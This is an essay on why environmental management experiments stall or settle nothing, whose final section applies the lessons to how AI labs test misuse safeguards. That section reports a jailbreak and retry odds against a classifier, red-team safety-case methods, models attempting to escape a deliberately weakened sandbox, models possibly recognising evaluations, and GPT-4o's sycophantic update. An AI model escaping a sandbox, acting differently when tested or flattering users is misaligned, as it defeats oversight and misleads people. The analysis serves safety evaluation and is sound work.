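Experts had not clearly foreseen the surge. In 1997 Walters warned that restoring spring floods could damage the trout fishery, but the opposite happened in 2008. His other warning, that small floods might rebuild beaches for boaters while doing too little for native fish, held up much better.

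An earlier attempt to directly reduce the number of trout had failed. In the springs of 2003 and 2004, managers made the river rise and fall more sharply each day to kill trout eggs. Avery, Korman and Copp (2013) estimated that 23% of nests failed in 2003 and 49% in 2004, compared with 2–11% in years with normal fluctuations. But a larger share of the young fish survived, which cancelled out the loss.

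The benefits also appeared before the harm, because sandbars form within days while fish populations respond over years. Someone who judged the flood by its first results would have called it a success. Managers could not undo its effect on the trout by returning the river to its normal level after 60 hours.

*Effects of High-Flow Experiments from Glen Canyon Dam* (Korman, Kaplinski and Melis, 2010) recommended close monitoring of the stretch immediately below the trout fishery before and after any future flood. Managers held the next flood in November 2012 instead of in spring. They also tried steadier flows. *Assessing Juvenile Native Fish Demographic Responses to a Steady Flow Experiment* (Finch, 2015) compared steady and fluctuating flows between 2009 and 2012, and found that the model that best explained the survival of young chub did not include flow. The comparison was difficult because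 the dam released unusually large amounts of water for most of 2011.

Scientists had no unflooded copy of the river for comparison, so they had to infer the flood's effect on trout mainly from timing and from detailed studies of young fish. They learned enough to stop treating a spring flood as harmless to the chub. Wyatt Cross, an ecologist who studied the 2008 flood, told High Country News that "we've got to be careful about these huge management actions". Whether the lesson was worth the risk depends largely on how often managers intended to flood the canyon. A single flood gained them a few months of larger beaches, but if they planned to flood regularly, it was much better to discover the problem early.

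### Fishing more in order to learn

The people who ran the tests in the badger trial and the canyon had little to gain from the treatment itself, but in New Zealand, fishing companies gained directly. The country introduced its Adaptive Management Programme in 1991 for fisheries where officials knew little about the size of the stock. According to Holdsworth (2004), in *What is a fisheries AMP?*, companies received a temporary increase in their catch limit in return for recording much more detail about where they fished and what they caught. The programme required a full review after five years.

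One of the fisheries was for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, off the northern North Island. In 1995 the government raised the annual limit from 190 tonnes to 1,190 tonnes and allotted the extra 1,000 to a small area called the Mercury-Colville box. The Ministry of Fisheries' *Orange Roughy Northern North Island (ORH 1)* gives these figures for the box. The survey index measures relative abundance. The ministry considered the 1998 values and the catch per tow for 2000 uncertain.

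| Fishing year | Catch (tonnes) | Average catch per tow in June | Survey index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | 230 | 8.3 | – |
| 1994–95 | 440 | 9.1 | 76,200 |
| 1995–96 | 915 | 5.4 | – |
| 1996–97 | 895 | 4.2 | – |
| 1997–98 | 295 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 1998–99 | 140 | 1.5 | – |
| 1999–2000 | 250 | 2.0 | 3,800 |

In 2001 scientists estimated that the box had held only 3,000–3,200 tonnes of orange roughy before fishing began. The extra allowance had therefore let companies take about a third of the original stock every year, when the sustainable catch was between 44 and 67 tonnes. Managers learned the stock's size through fishing that had reduced it to 10–15% of its original level by 2000.

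They had good reason to expect trouble. Orange roughy had collapsed elsewhere in New Zealand in the late 1980s, and the government had spent $45 million buying back fishing rights. There were also warnings during the programme. The catch per tow fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, and the 1998 survey found very few fish. Officials left that survey out of the rule meant to trigger a change in policy, because the water had been unusually warm and the fish might have moved. The doubt was legitimate, but there was no comparable unfished area to help resolve it, and the programme continued for two more years.

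The separate limit for the box partly contained the damage. In 2000 the government cut the total limit to 800 tonnes and the limit for the box to 30 tonnes. A year later it put the whole fishery into a second programme and raised the total limit to 1,400 tonnes, this time with limits for each area and each underwater hill.

### When learning becomes a pretext

When the ministry reviewed the second programme in 2007, it answered "Unknown" to the question of whether the catch was sustainable. The information collected since 2001 had not improved its understanding of the stock. Catch rates were a poor measure of abundance, partly because the new limits kept moving boats from one hill to another.

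*Risk and Uncertainty in New Zealand's Fisheries Management* (Hulme-Moir, 2017) argues that the programme required far too little evidence before raising a catch limit. Officials needed only a "reasonable probability" that the stock was larger than the size that supports the greatest sustainable catch, and a judgement that on balance the new limit would keep the stock healthy. Much of the information came from the companies that wanted to fish more.

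The increase also proved hard to reverse. Scientists abandoned the orange roughy programme in 2006, after concluding that it was too easy to deplete the stock by accident. The minister then reduced the limit, and a fishing company, Antons Trawling, challenged the decision. In 2008 the High Court held that the law did not let the minister set a new limit, even a lower one, without an estimate of the size of the stock, which nobody knew. The old limit could stay in force without an estimate. Parliament changed the law that year. Even so, Deepwater Group's *Orange Roughy (ORH 1)* (2020) shows that the 1,400-tonne limit was still in force in 2017–18, when boats caught only 881 tonnes.

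Defenders of the programme have a reasonable case. The ministry pointed out that many fisheries had no detailed stock assessment and argued that this alone should not rule out a change in the limit. The programme also required monitoring, regular reviews and commitments from the industry. By 2007 the northern fishery was the most heavily monitored orange roughy fishery in the country. Government observers had covered about half of the fishing until October 2006, when the minister asked for full coverage, which the fishery had not quite reached by the time of the review. The second programme was meant to spread boats out and take pressure off the depleted box as well as measure the stock. Ministers also sometimes refused proposals. In 2004, according to option4, a group that campaigns for recreational fishers, the minister rejected two proposed programmes for pale ghost shark and an increase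 for red gurnard, while approving several others.

This defence shows that the programme was not simply a cover for fishing more, but not that the extra fishing was necessary for learning. The government could have required observers and detailed records at the old limit, and would have needed higher catches only to study the effects of higher catches. A useful test of any such bargain is whether the managers would still want the change if they knew it would produce no information. If they would, the experiment is not the real reason for it. The same test would apply to an AI lab that loosened a restriction its customers disliked and called this research.

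The default when results are unclear also matters. In New Zealand, the higher limit tended to survive, so fishing companies had little reason to want a clear answer. If the old limit had returned automatically at the end of each term, they would have needed good evidence to keep fishing at the higher level.

### The same harm without a test

A policy that nobody tests can do as much damage as a bad experiment. Between 1975 and 1997 the British government killed more than 20,000 badgers, often around infected farms, while tuberculosis in cattle rose in parts of the country. If localised culling does spread the disease, this policy may have made matters worse for two decades, but nobody could tell because there were no control areas. The trial's reactive arm exposed the problem within about five years of the start.

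New Zealand also set many ordinary catch limits without knowing how much fishing the stocks could sustain. Hulme-Moir cites a 2006 estimate that size was unknown or uncertain for about 65% of the stocks with limits. Some of those limits may also have been too high, and there were fewer observers on board to notice.

This is a strong argument for testing a policy that a government already follows or is about to adopt, such as reactive culling. It is a much weaker argument for introducing a new danger in order to study it, which is mostly what the extra 1,000 tonnes of orange roughy involved.

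England later returned to culling without a randomised comparison. From 2013, farmers' groups killed 247,278 badgers under 73 licences, across almost 33,000 square kilometres. Outbreaks in the licensed areas fell by about 56%, but from 2017 farmers there also had to use a much more sensitive cattle test after many of the outbreaks. Godfray and colleagues think culling probably contributed to the fall, but say nobody can separate its effect statistically from that of the other measures. It is also unclear whether culling harmed neighbouring farms. After four years, outbreaks had fallen in the zone around the Gloucestershire cull and had not clearly changed around the one in Somerset, but other measures may have hidden the expected harm. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard, only one licence remained by June 2026, in Cumbria.

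## Why do so many management experiments stall or settle nothing?

The badger trial ended in an argument about statistics, but most planned management experiments never begin. In 1997 Walters counted 25 planning exercises for adaptive management of rivers and coasts that he had joined over two decades. Seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners could not think of a practical experiment. The rest either disappeared without a visible result or never got past refining a computer model.

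Ten years later he looked back on upwards of 100 attempts in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007). In most of them no experiment ever started, and the handful that did start had serious problems with monitoring. He traced most of the failures to three institutional causes:

- agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments require;
- decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty when choosing a policy;
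- nobody was willing to lead, which meant doing all the hard work of planning and running a complicated new programme.

These counts come from one man's experience, but a survey of the literature found a similar gap between recommending adaptive management and applying it. Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012), in *Adaptive management*, examined 187 papers from 2009 that used the term. More than half recommended the approach, but only 15 reported applying it, and those 15 included on average fewer than five of the approach's eight main steps. Nine of the 15 reported success. None compared its results with what ordinary management would have achieved, so even the reported successes are weak evidence that the approach was worth its cost.

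### Why officials avoid a clear test

Johnson and Pine argue in *Governing for Learning* that officials have rational incentives to avoid a real test of their policies. They would have to admit publicly that the current policy may be wrong, then answer for results they only partly control. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so their leaders are often poorly suited to running experiments. Managers in an AI company may well face similar incentives.

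Walters made much the same argument about delay. An official who acts decisively will hear at once from everyone who loses by it, and will be embarrassed if the policy disappoints, while one who waits can say that more research is needed. The problem may go away by itself, and if it doesn't, a successor may have to deal with it.

Scientists can have their own reasons to postpone a test. In seven of the 25 exercises, agencies had spent money on more data and more elaborate models instead of an experiment. Walters complained that researchers easily convince themselves and their funders that whatever process they study is essential to predicting a policy's effects.

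In the usual case, as Johnson and Pine describe it, managers call a programme adaptive, but nobody writes down rival hypotheses, pays for enough monitoring or decides what will change if the results are surprising. Years later the managers have plenty of data but have learned nothing they can use.

### Closing the sea around penguin colonies

South Africa's experiment with African penguins avoided many of these faults. It ran for more than a decade, with paired comparisons and regular outside review. Even so, it took 17 years and a lawsuit to get from the first experimental closures to a lasting settlement.

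African penguins breed only in South Africa and Namibia. They feed mainly on sardine and anchovy, which commercial boats catch by surrounding shoals with purse-seine nets. The South African population fell from about 52,000 breeding pairs in 2004 to 13,200 in 2019, according to *Report of the International Review Panel Regarding Fishing Closures* (Punt, Furness and colleagues, 2023). Parents with young chicks generally feed within 40 kilometres of the colony, so fishing nearby might leave them short of food. But the penguins also faced other threats, including a general scarcity of sardine, oil spills, seals that eat adults, and nests exposed to the sun because people had dug up the old seabird droppings in which penguins used to burrow.

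In 2008 the government began closing the sea within 20 kilometres of certain islands to purse-seine boats. It chose two pairs of islands, Dassen and Robben on the west coast and St Croix and Bird in the east. The plan was to close the waters around one island in each pair while the other stayed open, then swap them. Neighbouring islands have similar weather and fish, so a difference between them should reveal the effect of fishing, and the swap should cancel out any lasting advantage of one island over the other.

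The first dispute was over how often to swap closures between islands. According to Hagen, Jarre and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the state of knowledge on fishing exclusions*, the fisheries scientist Butterworth wanted to switch every year to get more comparisons, while several penguin biologists wanted closures of at least five years to give slow effects more time to appear. Both western islands stayed open to fishing in 2010 while the argument continued. An outside panel then proposed a compromise, and the government adopted three-year blocks. A feasibility study planned for two years ran until the end of 2014, and the full experiment followed.

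Researchers recorded chicks' body condition, growth and survival, the proportion that fledged, and how far and how long the parents travelled for food. In the east they could measure only chick condition and feeding trips. They did not try to detect a change in the number of penguins, because most birds don't breed until they are four to six. The experiment wasn't designed to measure adult survival either.

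### Two analyses of the same birds

By 2014 Hagen and colleagues had made 20 comparisons between open and closed years. Fifteen favoured the closures, but only five of the 20 were statistically significant, four in favour and one against. MARAM, a fisheries modelling group at the University of Cape Town, interpreted the evidence differently. Some of its models linked larger catches near the islands to healthier penguins. One proposed explanation was that boats break up shoals, making the fish easier for penguins to catch.

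Researchers disagreed partly over whether to analyse the size of the catch or whether the island was closed to fishing. When fish are plentiful, boats catch more and penguins eat better, so large catches can coincide with fat chicks even if fishing harms the penguins. Comparing open years with closed ones largely avoids this problem because the closure schedule did not depend on how many fish there were, so Punt and colleagues preferred that comparison.

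The two groups also disagreed about what to count. The biologists analysed measurements of individual chicks, while the modellers used one average per island per year. Averaging loses information, but chicks on the same island in the same month share the same food and weather, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent tests. One of the biologists' tests for Robben Island had about 8,000 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations it assumed, although the island had been closed for only three years. The panel found that the two methods, which the groups had argued over for years, gave similar results once the analysis of individual chicks allowed for their shared conditions.

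In the eastern half of the experiment, boats caught very little near Bird Island even in most of the years when it was open, so closing it changed almost nothing. Near St Croix, they made sizeable catches in 2017, when the area was supposed to be closed. Ships had also begun refuelling at sea nearby in 2016, and the noise may have disturbed the birds. The panel did not consider the eastern results reliable.

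### A small effect on a fast decline

Punt and colleagues concluded that closures at the two western islands, Dassen and Robben, would probably raise the population's yearly growth rate by 0.71 to 1.51 percentage points. Dassen's colony had been shrinking by about 13% a year and Robben's by about 10%.

A colony that loses 10% of its birds every year while boats fish nearby will halve in about 6.6 years. On these estimates, it would halve in 7.1 to 7.8 years with a closure. After ten years, the colony would have 8–18% more penguins than without the closure, but it would still be about 60% smaller than at the start.

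The true benefit may be larger, because the estimates leave out improved survival among adults and among young birds past their first year, which the panel thought likely. Penguins often feed more than 20 kilometres from their colonies, so a closure that matched their feeding grounds might help them more.

The experiment may also have tested a minor cause of the decline. Adult penguins died at much higher rates when the western sardine stock fell below about 25–30% of its maximum, and the panel thought this might be the strongest influence on their numbers, at least at Robben Island. In 2016 the fishery took more than 70% of the estimated stock, which was then under 200,000 tonnes. Moving boats 20 kilometres away from an island does not reduce that catch. Earlier modelling had suggested that changing the national catch rules would make little difference to the penguins, but the panel wanted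 scientists to recheck this because the stock was now more depleted.

### From the panel to the court

An advisory forum had already met for more than 50 hours to try to get the two sides to agree. As a last resort, it recommended closing about half of the penguins' important feeding areas to fishing. The panel replied that half was not automatically the right balance. It suggested, as one option, enlarging each closure until the extra benefit to penguins no longer exceeded the extra cost to the fishery.

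In 2022 the government introduced interim closures around six colonies. The following year the environment minister, Barbara Creecy, decided to keep closures there for at least ten years, with a review after six. According to the South African Government's *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment on measures protecting the African penguin*, she promised to implement any consensus the two sides reached, and warned that limits on fishing would not be enough to save the species. Seabird Tracking Database's *African Penguin* objects that she did not adopt the method the panel had endorsed for drawing the boundaries.

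Two conservation groups, BirdLife South Africa and SANCCOB, sued in March 2024. They called the minister's closures "biologically meaningless", according to GroundUp's *Court limits fishing to protect African Penguins*. The parties settled the night before the hearing, and on 18 March 2025 the Pretoria High Court made their agreement an order. The order set aside the minister's decision without an admission that the decision had been unlawful. New closures apply around the six colonies all year for ten years, with a review after six years. The fishing associations told Mongabay (2025) that the new areas were about halfway between the interim closures and what the conservation groups had asked for.

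### Did the experiment delay protection?

The conservation groups describe a long and harmful delay. BirdLife South Africa's *High Court victory for the Critically Endangered African Penguin* describes "six years of battling disagreement from fisheries scientists", during which the number of breeding pairs fell from 15,187 in 2018 to an estimated 8,750 at the end of 2023. The groups' lawyer, Kate Handley, spoke of inaction since 2018.

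The fishing associations accepted the settlement as a compromise, but told GroundUp that fishing, near the colonies or in general, was not the primary cause of the penguins' decline. They hoped that scientists could now use their limited resources to find out what was. They also had a lot to lose, although most of the fishery would survive the closures. allAfrica's *Island closures are painted as an economic cost to the fishing industry* gives the industry's own figures for the whole fishery, about 5,100 jobs and R5.5 billion a year, and a consultants' estimate that the penguin colonies were worth R2–4.5 billion in 2023. The panel thought that the model used to estimate the lost catch probably overstated it.

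The alternating closures themselves probably did the penguins fairly little harm. If the western islands had been closed continuously from 2008 to 2019 instead of about half the time, they would have ended with perhaps 5–10% more birds, by the panel's estimates. It is also far from certain that the government would have closed them continuously without an experiment. Punt and colleagues point out that without one, managers would have had to rely on analogy and expert opinion, which the industry could have disputed even more easily.

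The delay after 2018 is harder to defend, because Sherley, Barham and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference reveals positive but subtle effects of experimental fishery closures*, had already reached roughly the conclusion that the panel reached in 2023. The remaining dispute was largely about whether such a small benefit justified the cost to the fishery, and more data on chicks could not settle that. The experiment did help make lasting protection possible, by providing evidence that a panel of outsiders could accept. But nobody had agreed beforehand how to use the evidence, and the argument over it became a reason to delay protection.

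### When the starting date becomes an excuse

An experiment may also settle nothing because the treatment began at an unlucky time, or because its defenders can plausibly claim that it did. The standard example is Canada's salmon hatcheries, which did well at first and then badly. The programme was supposed to run pilot studies for ten years and then expand whatever had worked best. When survival at sea collapsed, its biologists argued that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water than wild fish, perhaps because more of them carried diseases that warmth makes worse.

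Statisticians call this a time-treatment interaction, meaning that the effect of a treatment depends on conditions at the time. Neither counting more wild salmon nor building more hatcheries in the same year can rule it out. Research into the suspected disease doesn't help much either, because if the disease turns out to be harmless, defenders can suggest another mechanism.

Staggered starts can help separate competing explanations. Suppose three hatcheries open five years apart and the ocean turns warm in year 6. If the first hatchery then fails, the reason could be that any hatchery does well for five years and then fails, or that hatchery fish do well until the water warms.

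| Hatchery opens in | Explanation | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Hatcheries fail with age | High survival | Low | Low |
| Year 1 | Warm water | High survival | Low | Low |
| Year 6 | Hatcheries fail with age | – | High survival | Low |
| Year 6 | Warm water | – | Low | Low |
| Year 11 | Hatcheries fail with age | – | – | High survival |
| Year 11 | Warm water | – | – | Low |

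The first hatchery gives the same results under both explanations, however carefully anyone monitors it. The second distinguishes the two explanations within five years, and the third shows whether the pattern repeats. Some hatcheries in Canada opened in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after the water had begun to warm. Walters and Holling reported that these hatcheries seemed to be going through the same rise and fall, which counts against the warm-water explanation. But there were only a few of them, and nobody had planned their openings as a test.

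A planned version would have been slow and expensive. Walters and Holling estimated that it would take about 25 years, instead of the ten set aside for pilot studies, and that staggered designs generally need far more separate units than field researchers consider practical. The agency would also have had to keep opening hatcheries while the older ones appeared to be failing. Scientists had also proposed cutting the number of young salmon released to see whether the survivors did better. Walters estimated that this would cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost catches, depending on how one values sport fishing.

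Staggering is more practical when a treatment takes effect quickly and managers can reverse it. The penguin experiment gained some of the benefit of staggering because the islands in each pair were closed to fishing in different years. In 2011, the first year of Robben's closure, its chicks were in the worst condition yet recorded on the west coast. If that had been the only closure, the fishing industry could have called closures useless, and conservationists could have blamed a bad year.

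### What to settle before the results arrive

Staggered starts remove one excuse, but people who dislike a result can find others unless they have agreed beforehand what it will mean. For the result to be binding, they need to agree on at least the outcome to measure, the size of effect that matters, the rule for acting on the result, and the experiment's end date.

Choosing the outcome includes choosing how to calculate it. In the South African experiment, everyone cared about the number of penguins, but the researchers measured chicks and feeding trips. To estimate population growth from chick condition, they had to use a relationship between weight and survival from macaroni penguins, a different species. They also had to decide whether to add or average the effects on chick condition and chick survival. The panel decided that adding them was more appropriate and left feeding trips out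 of the total, but by then researchers had been collecting data for 15 years and each side knew which choices favoured it.

How long an experiment must run depends on the size of the effect that matters. Analysts used a change of one percentage point in yearly growth as a reference. Statistical power calculations in 2016, eight years after the first closures, indicated that the experiment could give meaningful results within 20 years of its start. But a population that shrinks by 8% a year, as South Africa's penguins had been doing since 2005, loses about four-fifths of its size in 20 years. If the organisers had known this in 2008, they might have chosen a larger contrast, or kept the closures in place while they looked for a quicker test.

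An agreed threshold also needs a rule for close results. Of the panel's six main estimates for the western islands, five were at least one percentage point and the sixth was 0.71. The sixth came from applying the modellers' yearly averages to Robben Island, so under a rule of "close the island if the benefit reaches 1%", the disputed choice of method would have determined whether Robben was closed. A better rule would specify in advance which analysis to use and what happens if the result is unclear. For an endangered species, a reasonable default is to keep the protection, since the birds may not survive a long wait for better evidence. In return, the fishing industry could fairly ask for a set date to reconsider the closure.

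American duck hunting is a rare example of a rule that managers have kept using. Johnson and Pine describe how, since 1995, scientists have compared several population models' predictions with what happened to the ducks, adjusted their confidence in each model, and used the result to guide the next year's hunting regulations. Officials have to set regulations every year, so they gain nothing by postponing the decision.

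But the duck programme also shows a drawback of fixing everything in advance. Its original aim was to maximise the number of birds that hunters could sustainably shoot. Managers later realised that hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying it, so it would have been foolish to keep the first aim forever. Johnson and Pine recommend keeping a written record of the aims, models, results and reasons for every change. Managers can then correct a bad plan, but it is harder for them to quietly change the test because they dislike the answer.

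The South African court order does set dates, with a review due in 2031 and closures running until 2035, the year by which scientists have predicted that the species could be functionally extinct in the wild. The six years before the review are long enough for some of the chicks hatched under the closures to start breeding. But the order covers all six colonies at once, so none of the six will be fully open for comparison. Reviewers will be able to see whether penguin numbers have risen or fallen, but will find it much harder to tell how much the closures affected them.

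## What do AI labs learn about their safeguards now?

AI labs usually apply a safeguard to every user of a public model at once, much as South Africa's court order closed the sea around all six penguin colonies. This leaves no comparison group, so the labs rely on tests before release and on what they notice afterwards. The first months of Anthropic's Fable 5 are an example.

In its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic planned to make them catch fewer harmless requests. Within days, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of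 cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

These figures are less informative than they look. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions. They then trigger in 500 of every 10,000 sessions, and at most one of those triggers is justified. If the safeguards missed the dangerous session, the trigger rate would still be about 5%.

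The 99% figure also doesn't account for attackers trying again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection the classifier provides therefore depends on how soon the lab notices the attempts and bans the account, which a test of single prompts can't measure.

### Testing the parts and the whole

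According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test safeguards separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, while combined tests can reveal failures that occur only when components interact. Fable 5.1, released in September, had a failure of this kind. The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model to which the safeguards redirect requests. Someone who tested only the classifier might have counted those redirected requests as successes for the classifier.

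The Forum lists several ways to run such tests: internal safety teams, outside red teams, access for researchers, bug bounties, and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. None of these compares ordinary users randomly assigned to different safeguards.

Tests on prepared examples also become less reliable if the examples end up in the model's training data. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. One criticism in the review was that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into training. Anthropic called the criticism fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

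### How a safety case produces a risk estimate

A lab that knows how long experts need to break its safeguards still has to decide whether that is long enough. It can do so with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

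Threat experts first write a set of dangerous requests that such a person would plausibly make. A paid red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how much time each tester spends evading safeguards and how many requests succeed. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. It estimates the penalty by having another team try to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

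The next step converts time into harm:

expected harm per year = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates the harm without the model and then with it. The difference, called uplift, is the harm the model adds.

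Safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. If someone would need t days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards along the way adds E days, they would need t + E days with safeguards.

Suppose that evading the safeguards doubles the time everything takes, so that a person who gives up after 100 days gets only as far as they would have got in 50 with an unprotected model. The following figures are invented for illustration:

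| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success, no AI | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 days | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 300 days | 10% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.75% |

With 20 attempts a year, the protected model adds about 0.12 successes a year, or one every eight years. The unprotected model would add 0.28, or one every three and a half years. The red team's results would be the same if there were two attempts a year, in which case the protected model would add one success in about 80 years, or 200, in which case it would add more than one every year.

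Most of the inputs come from judgement:

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| Time people will spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Dangerous requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
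| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, adjusted by experts for illegal methods that testers can't use |

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The calculation assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, so safeguards neither deter anyone from starting nor send them to a competitor. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected model, only more slowly. Red teams can't test either assumption, because the developer pays them to keep going.

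The safety case also covers what happens after release. The red team keeps working, and the developer offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. The developer also promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated what would happen if a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices needed time to carry out their plans. They concede that the argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests.

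Someone must also choose the acceptable level, and may later change it. In its August report, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company thinks its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but it would be easier to trust if Anthropic had chosen it before knowing whether its models would meet it.

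### Testing actively, deploying passively

A lab that followed this safety case would be practising almost textbook passive adaptive management, with the red team supplying the updates. Anthropic's approach with Fable 5 was also passive. The company loosened a strict setting to stop blocking harmless work, rather than to test which of several beliefs about misuse was right, and it could not separate the effects of the change from those of everything else that happened that summer.

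Labs do probe actively in their tests. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, to see whether its models would try to get out. Mythos 5.2 tried in about 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). Such tests are useful and much safer than weakening a sandbox in ordinary use. But they depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

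The rest of the process may not even qualify as passive management, since a passive manager needs a model specific enough to be wrong. Ajeya Cotra complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to propose hypotheses about risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. She doesn't call for experiments on users, but Walters and Holling thought active management should begin with rival hypotheses.

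### A live comparison that missed the problem

Labs already run comparisons on the public for other purposes. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users, normally chosen at random, and compares the results. OpenAI ran one before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A week after the update, the company described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

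The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by the measures OpenAI uses for such tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. The offline evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that measured sycophancy. It weighed the favourable results against the testers' unease and released the update.

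The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people tend to like agreement and a more sycophantic model could score better on every measure the company was using. The update also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was training the model partly on the same kind of feedback it later used to judge the result. The company believed this new reward had weakened another one that had kept sycophancy in check, in effect loosening a safeguard unintentionally.

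A lab could make the same mistake with a classifier. If it randomly gave some users a looser threshold and measured satisfaction, that group would almost certainly report higher satisfaction, because people who get answers complain less than people who get refusals. The comparison would be valid, but it would not measure misuse. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something the metrics did not show, and the company later promised to let such concerns block a release even when the A/B results were good.

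### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's newest models resemble an experiment on safeguards more than GPT-4o's update did. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards, and organisations that want it must apply through a verification programme for the life sciences or for cybersecurity. Because only Mythos 5.2 users have to be verified, a difference in misuse between the two groups couldn't be attributed to the safeguards alone.

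But Anthropic doesn't assign people to these groups at random. Suppose ten in every million Fable users attempt serious misuse and the safeguards stop eight of them. Suppose also that only one in a million Mythos users, whom Anthropic has vetted, attempts it and nothing stops that person. Fable would then have twice as much successful misuse per user as Mythos, even though its safeguards stopped 80% of attempts.

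The comparison could also make Mythos look more dangerous than it is. Security researchers look for weaknesses in software for a living, so an automated monitor would probably flag far more of their conversations than the average Fable user's. Analysts could adjust for profession or the size of the organisation, but not for users' intentions, which nobody records. The early surveys of closed reefs on the Great Barrier Reef had the same problem.

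Anthropic can use Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to measure how much its safeguards reduce performance, because it can choose the tasks it gives them. When it ran both on the benchmark Terminal-Bench, Fable scored 5.1 points lower. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The model and the tasks were identical, and only the safeguards differed. The benchmark therefore gives a precise figure for the lost performance, but it includes no attackers who might give up or go elsewhere, so a lab that relied on it would still have only an expert guess at how much harm its safeguards prevent.

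### When nothing goes wrong

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to judge how much protection safeguards provide when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. That part covered harm that the models might cause by pursuing their own goals, not misuse by people. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the models' training.

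METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR said that nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed.

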